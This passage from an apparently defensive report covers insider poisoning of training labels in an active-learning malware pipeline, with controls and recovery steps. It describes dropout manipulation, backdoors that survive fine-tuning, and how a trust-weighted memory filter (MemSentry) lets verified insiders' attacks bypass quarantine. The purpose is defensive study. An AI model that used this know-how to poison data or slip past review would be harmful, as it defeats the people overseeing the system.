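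An attacker can also target that randomness. NIST describes an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. By manipulating which parts switch off, the attacker lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes. Every training example could be correct, so a list of the data would not expose the attack. An auditor who reused the manipulated random choices would reproduce the attack. The two-person method for choosing a selection seed could also protect the training seed, as long as the engineer can't change how the program uses it.

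Other tests examine the finished model. Membership inference, which NIST covers as a privacy attack, estimates whether a model was trained on a particular example. The simplest version counts the example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training data. Privacy auditors also plant canaries, artificial examples that are easy to identify, and check whether the model's output reflects them. A team could use both techniques to check that a model was trained on the approved data. But neither can show that it was trained on nothing else, and an insider may have added only 20 examples.

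### Dividing the work

A file passes through several stages on its way to the model, and a single insider can do much more harm with access to two of them. The table gives the main ways to divide that access:

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who control selection can't label | One person choosing a file and then mislabelling it | Less cover when staff are away | An engineer and a labeller |
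| Random assignment | A manager steering a file to a particular labeller | Specialists see fewer files in their field | Labellers who happen to share a file |
| Two approvals for every merge | One engineer changing anyone's labels | A second engineer's time each round | Both approvers |
| A separate group labels the evaluation set | Labellers hiding the damage from their own false labels | 2,000 labels for a set of 1,000, with two people per item | A labeller and an evaluator |

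With ten rounds of 1,000 labels each, the evaluation set would add 20% to the number of labels the team buys. It would also need new examples over time, because old malware is a poor test of a current detector.

To give the second approver something useful to check, a program can recalculate the final labels from the original answers and list only the differences, which the approver compares with the adjudicators' signed decisions. The storage system should refuse any merge that lacks two signatures. A written policy is weaker protection, as xAI found when someone bypassed its code review and changed Grok's prompt.

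Random assignment makes collusion harder in a large group. Suppose three people label each file and two labellers collude. In a team of ten, both colluders will receive the same file 8/120 = 6.7% of the time, so they can outvote the third person on about 67 files in a batch of 1,000. In a team of 100, this happens less than once per batch on average. The colluders also can't choose which files they share. A large group gives less protection if one person can buy many accounts.

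A team of three can't give each of these roles to a different person. It could prioritise the evaluation set and have someone outside the team hold the log's latest hash and approve merges. Each member would still have a lot of power, but no single person could change both the data and every record of the change.

### What happens when a system trusts its insiders

Trust scores seem to offer a way to reduce the work of checking, since a system could check unfamiliar accounts closely and established staff less strictly. Roy and Basu's study of agent memory is a useful test of this idea, although it doesn't involve training data.

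Their system, MemSentry, accepts each proposed note, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it. It gives each note a risk score:

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30s + 0.20a + 0.15d + 0.10r

T is trust in the source, from 0 for an unknown outsider to 1 for an employee whose identity the system has verified. The other terms also range from 0 to 1. They measure how dangerous the content seems (s), how far it affects components the writer isn't authorised to change (a), the predicted damage to security (d) and the share of the system it affects (r). The system quarantines a note if R is at least 0.70.

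For a verified employee, the first term is zero, and so is the fourth, because the system multiplies predicted damage by 1 − T. The other three terms can raise R to at most 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. MemSentry therefore quarantined none of the 1,000 test notes, 300 of which were attacks, when Roy and Basu treated them all as the work of a verified insider. It quarantines every note from an unverified outsider.

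Roy and Basu intended this result. The system is supposed to send dangerous notes from insiders to human review, but whether it does depends on the classifier. The test set had 300 notes that were ambiguous enough to need review. When the insider was authorised to change every component, the best of four classifiers sent 91% of these notes to review and the worst sent 2.7%.

The system also accepted some outright attacks from insiders. A separate set of 20 notes was arranged in ten pairs with similar wording but different security implications. Two of the notes were attacks, and two of the classifiers accepted both. The classifier that did best in the main test sent 19 of the 20 notes to review, including nearly all the harmless ones. No classifier judged both notes correctly in more than three of the ten pairs.

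GPT-4 wrote the main test notes, so the percentages may not apply to a real workplace, but the arithmetic would apply anywhere. The basic mistake is to treat a verified identity as evidence of honesty. A label also gives a classifier less to examine than a note does, since it may be only the word "benign". Random checks should therefore cover senior analysts at the same rate as new ones.

Stricter permissions also create more review work. When the insider was authorised for half of the components, MemSentry sent about half of the harmless notes to review, compared with about 1% when the insider was authorised for all of the components.

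### Where official guidance falls short

The NSA says organisations must protect data against insider threats from the moment it arrives. It also says they need to verify and validate a system each time new data or user feedback enters the model, which in active learning means every round. However, most of the detailed advice on poisoning concerns data from the web or other outside suppliers.

Some of that advice could mislead a team looking for an insider. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. But an insider who falsifies ten labels a round would cause a gradual change, and a new malware family could cause an abrupt one. The NSA also suggests that if there are only a few poisoned examples, a team can add clean data to outnumber them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments,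 however, adding clean data barely weakened the attack.

An insider may be an engineer who can alter the training process. NIST's 2025 taxonomy says that defending against attackers who control the training code or settings remains challenging, and it calls designing models that withstand such attacks a critical open problem.

NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. NIST's announcement (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents. For training data, the 2025 documents remain the main guidance from both agencies.

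### Recovering from an attack

Suppose a malware team runs ten monthly rounds of 1,000 labels and then discovers that an analyst has marked one spyware family benign since round 4. A careful recovery would look like this:

1. Stop retraining, suspend the analyst's account and preserve all the records.
2. Restore the training set and model from the end of round 3.
3. Have trusted people re-label the analyst's files from round 4, and retrain.
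4. Use the new model to select round 5 again, label any files that lack a trusted label, and retrain. Repeat for the later rounds.
5. Test the result on an evaluation set that the analyst couldn't reach.

The team can keep the original selection for round 4, because the model that made it had not yet learned from any false labels. Poisoned models chose the batches from round 5 onwards. Correcting the labels in those batches isn't enough, because the team may still have no labels for the files that a clean model would have chosen.

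In the binary search from the theory section, the learner collected 13 correct labels in the wrong half after the false label at 0.5. If the team later corrects the first label, all 14 labels are true, but together they show only that the cut-off lies somewhere below 0.5, which the corrected label shows by itself. The learner needs another 13 labels to find the cut-off among the remaining 5,000 positions.

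Real recoveries should waste less than that, because the clean model will probably choose some files that already have honest labels. If it chooses 60% of them again in rounds 5 to 10, the team needs 2,400 new labels instead of 6,000. The team also has to replace the analyst's own labels, up to 700 if the analyst handled 100 files a round. It can keep honest labels on files the clean model doesn't choose, as long as the files aren't suspect. For a malware detector, using some of the new labels on current files may be better than reconstructing every old batch.

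Choosing the round to restore is harder if nobody knows when the attack began. If the team kept the model from every round, it can test each one on a spyware file that the current model gets wrong. The attack must have begun by the round of the first model to fail, but the false labels may have taken several rounds to have an effect. The team should go back further than the first failure, or re-label that account's earlier work.

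Continuing to train the current model on corrected labels would be quicker than starting again from a clean saved model. In some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, later clean training removed most of a backdoor, but a team that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether this has worked. Starting again from the clean model avoids this problem.

The team also needs a working detector in the meantime. The model from round 3 is seven months old, long enough for concept drift to have weakened it badly. The team could run it alongside the current, poisoned model and send files on which the two disagree to trusted analysts. This would catch spyware that only the poisoned model misses, but not new malware that both miss.

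If the team can't establish that any round was clean, it has to return to the starting set. That works only if the set was clean and someone kept a copy that the insider couldn't edit.
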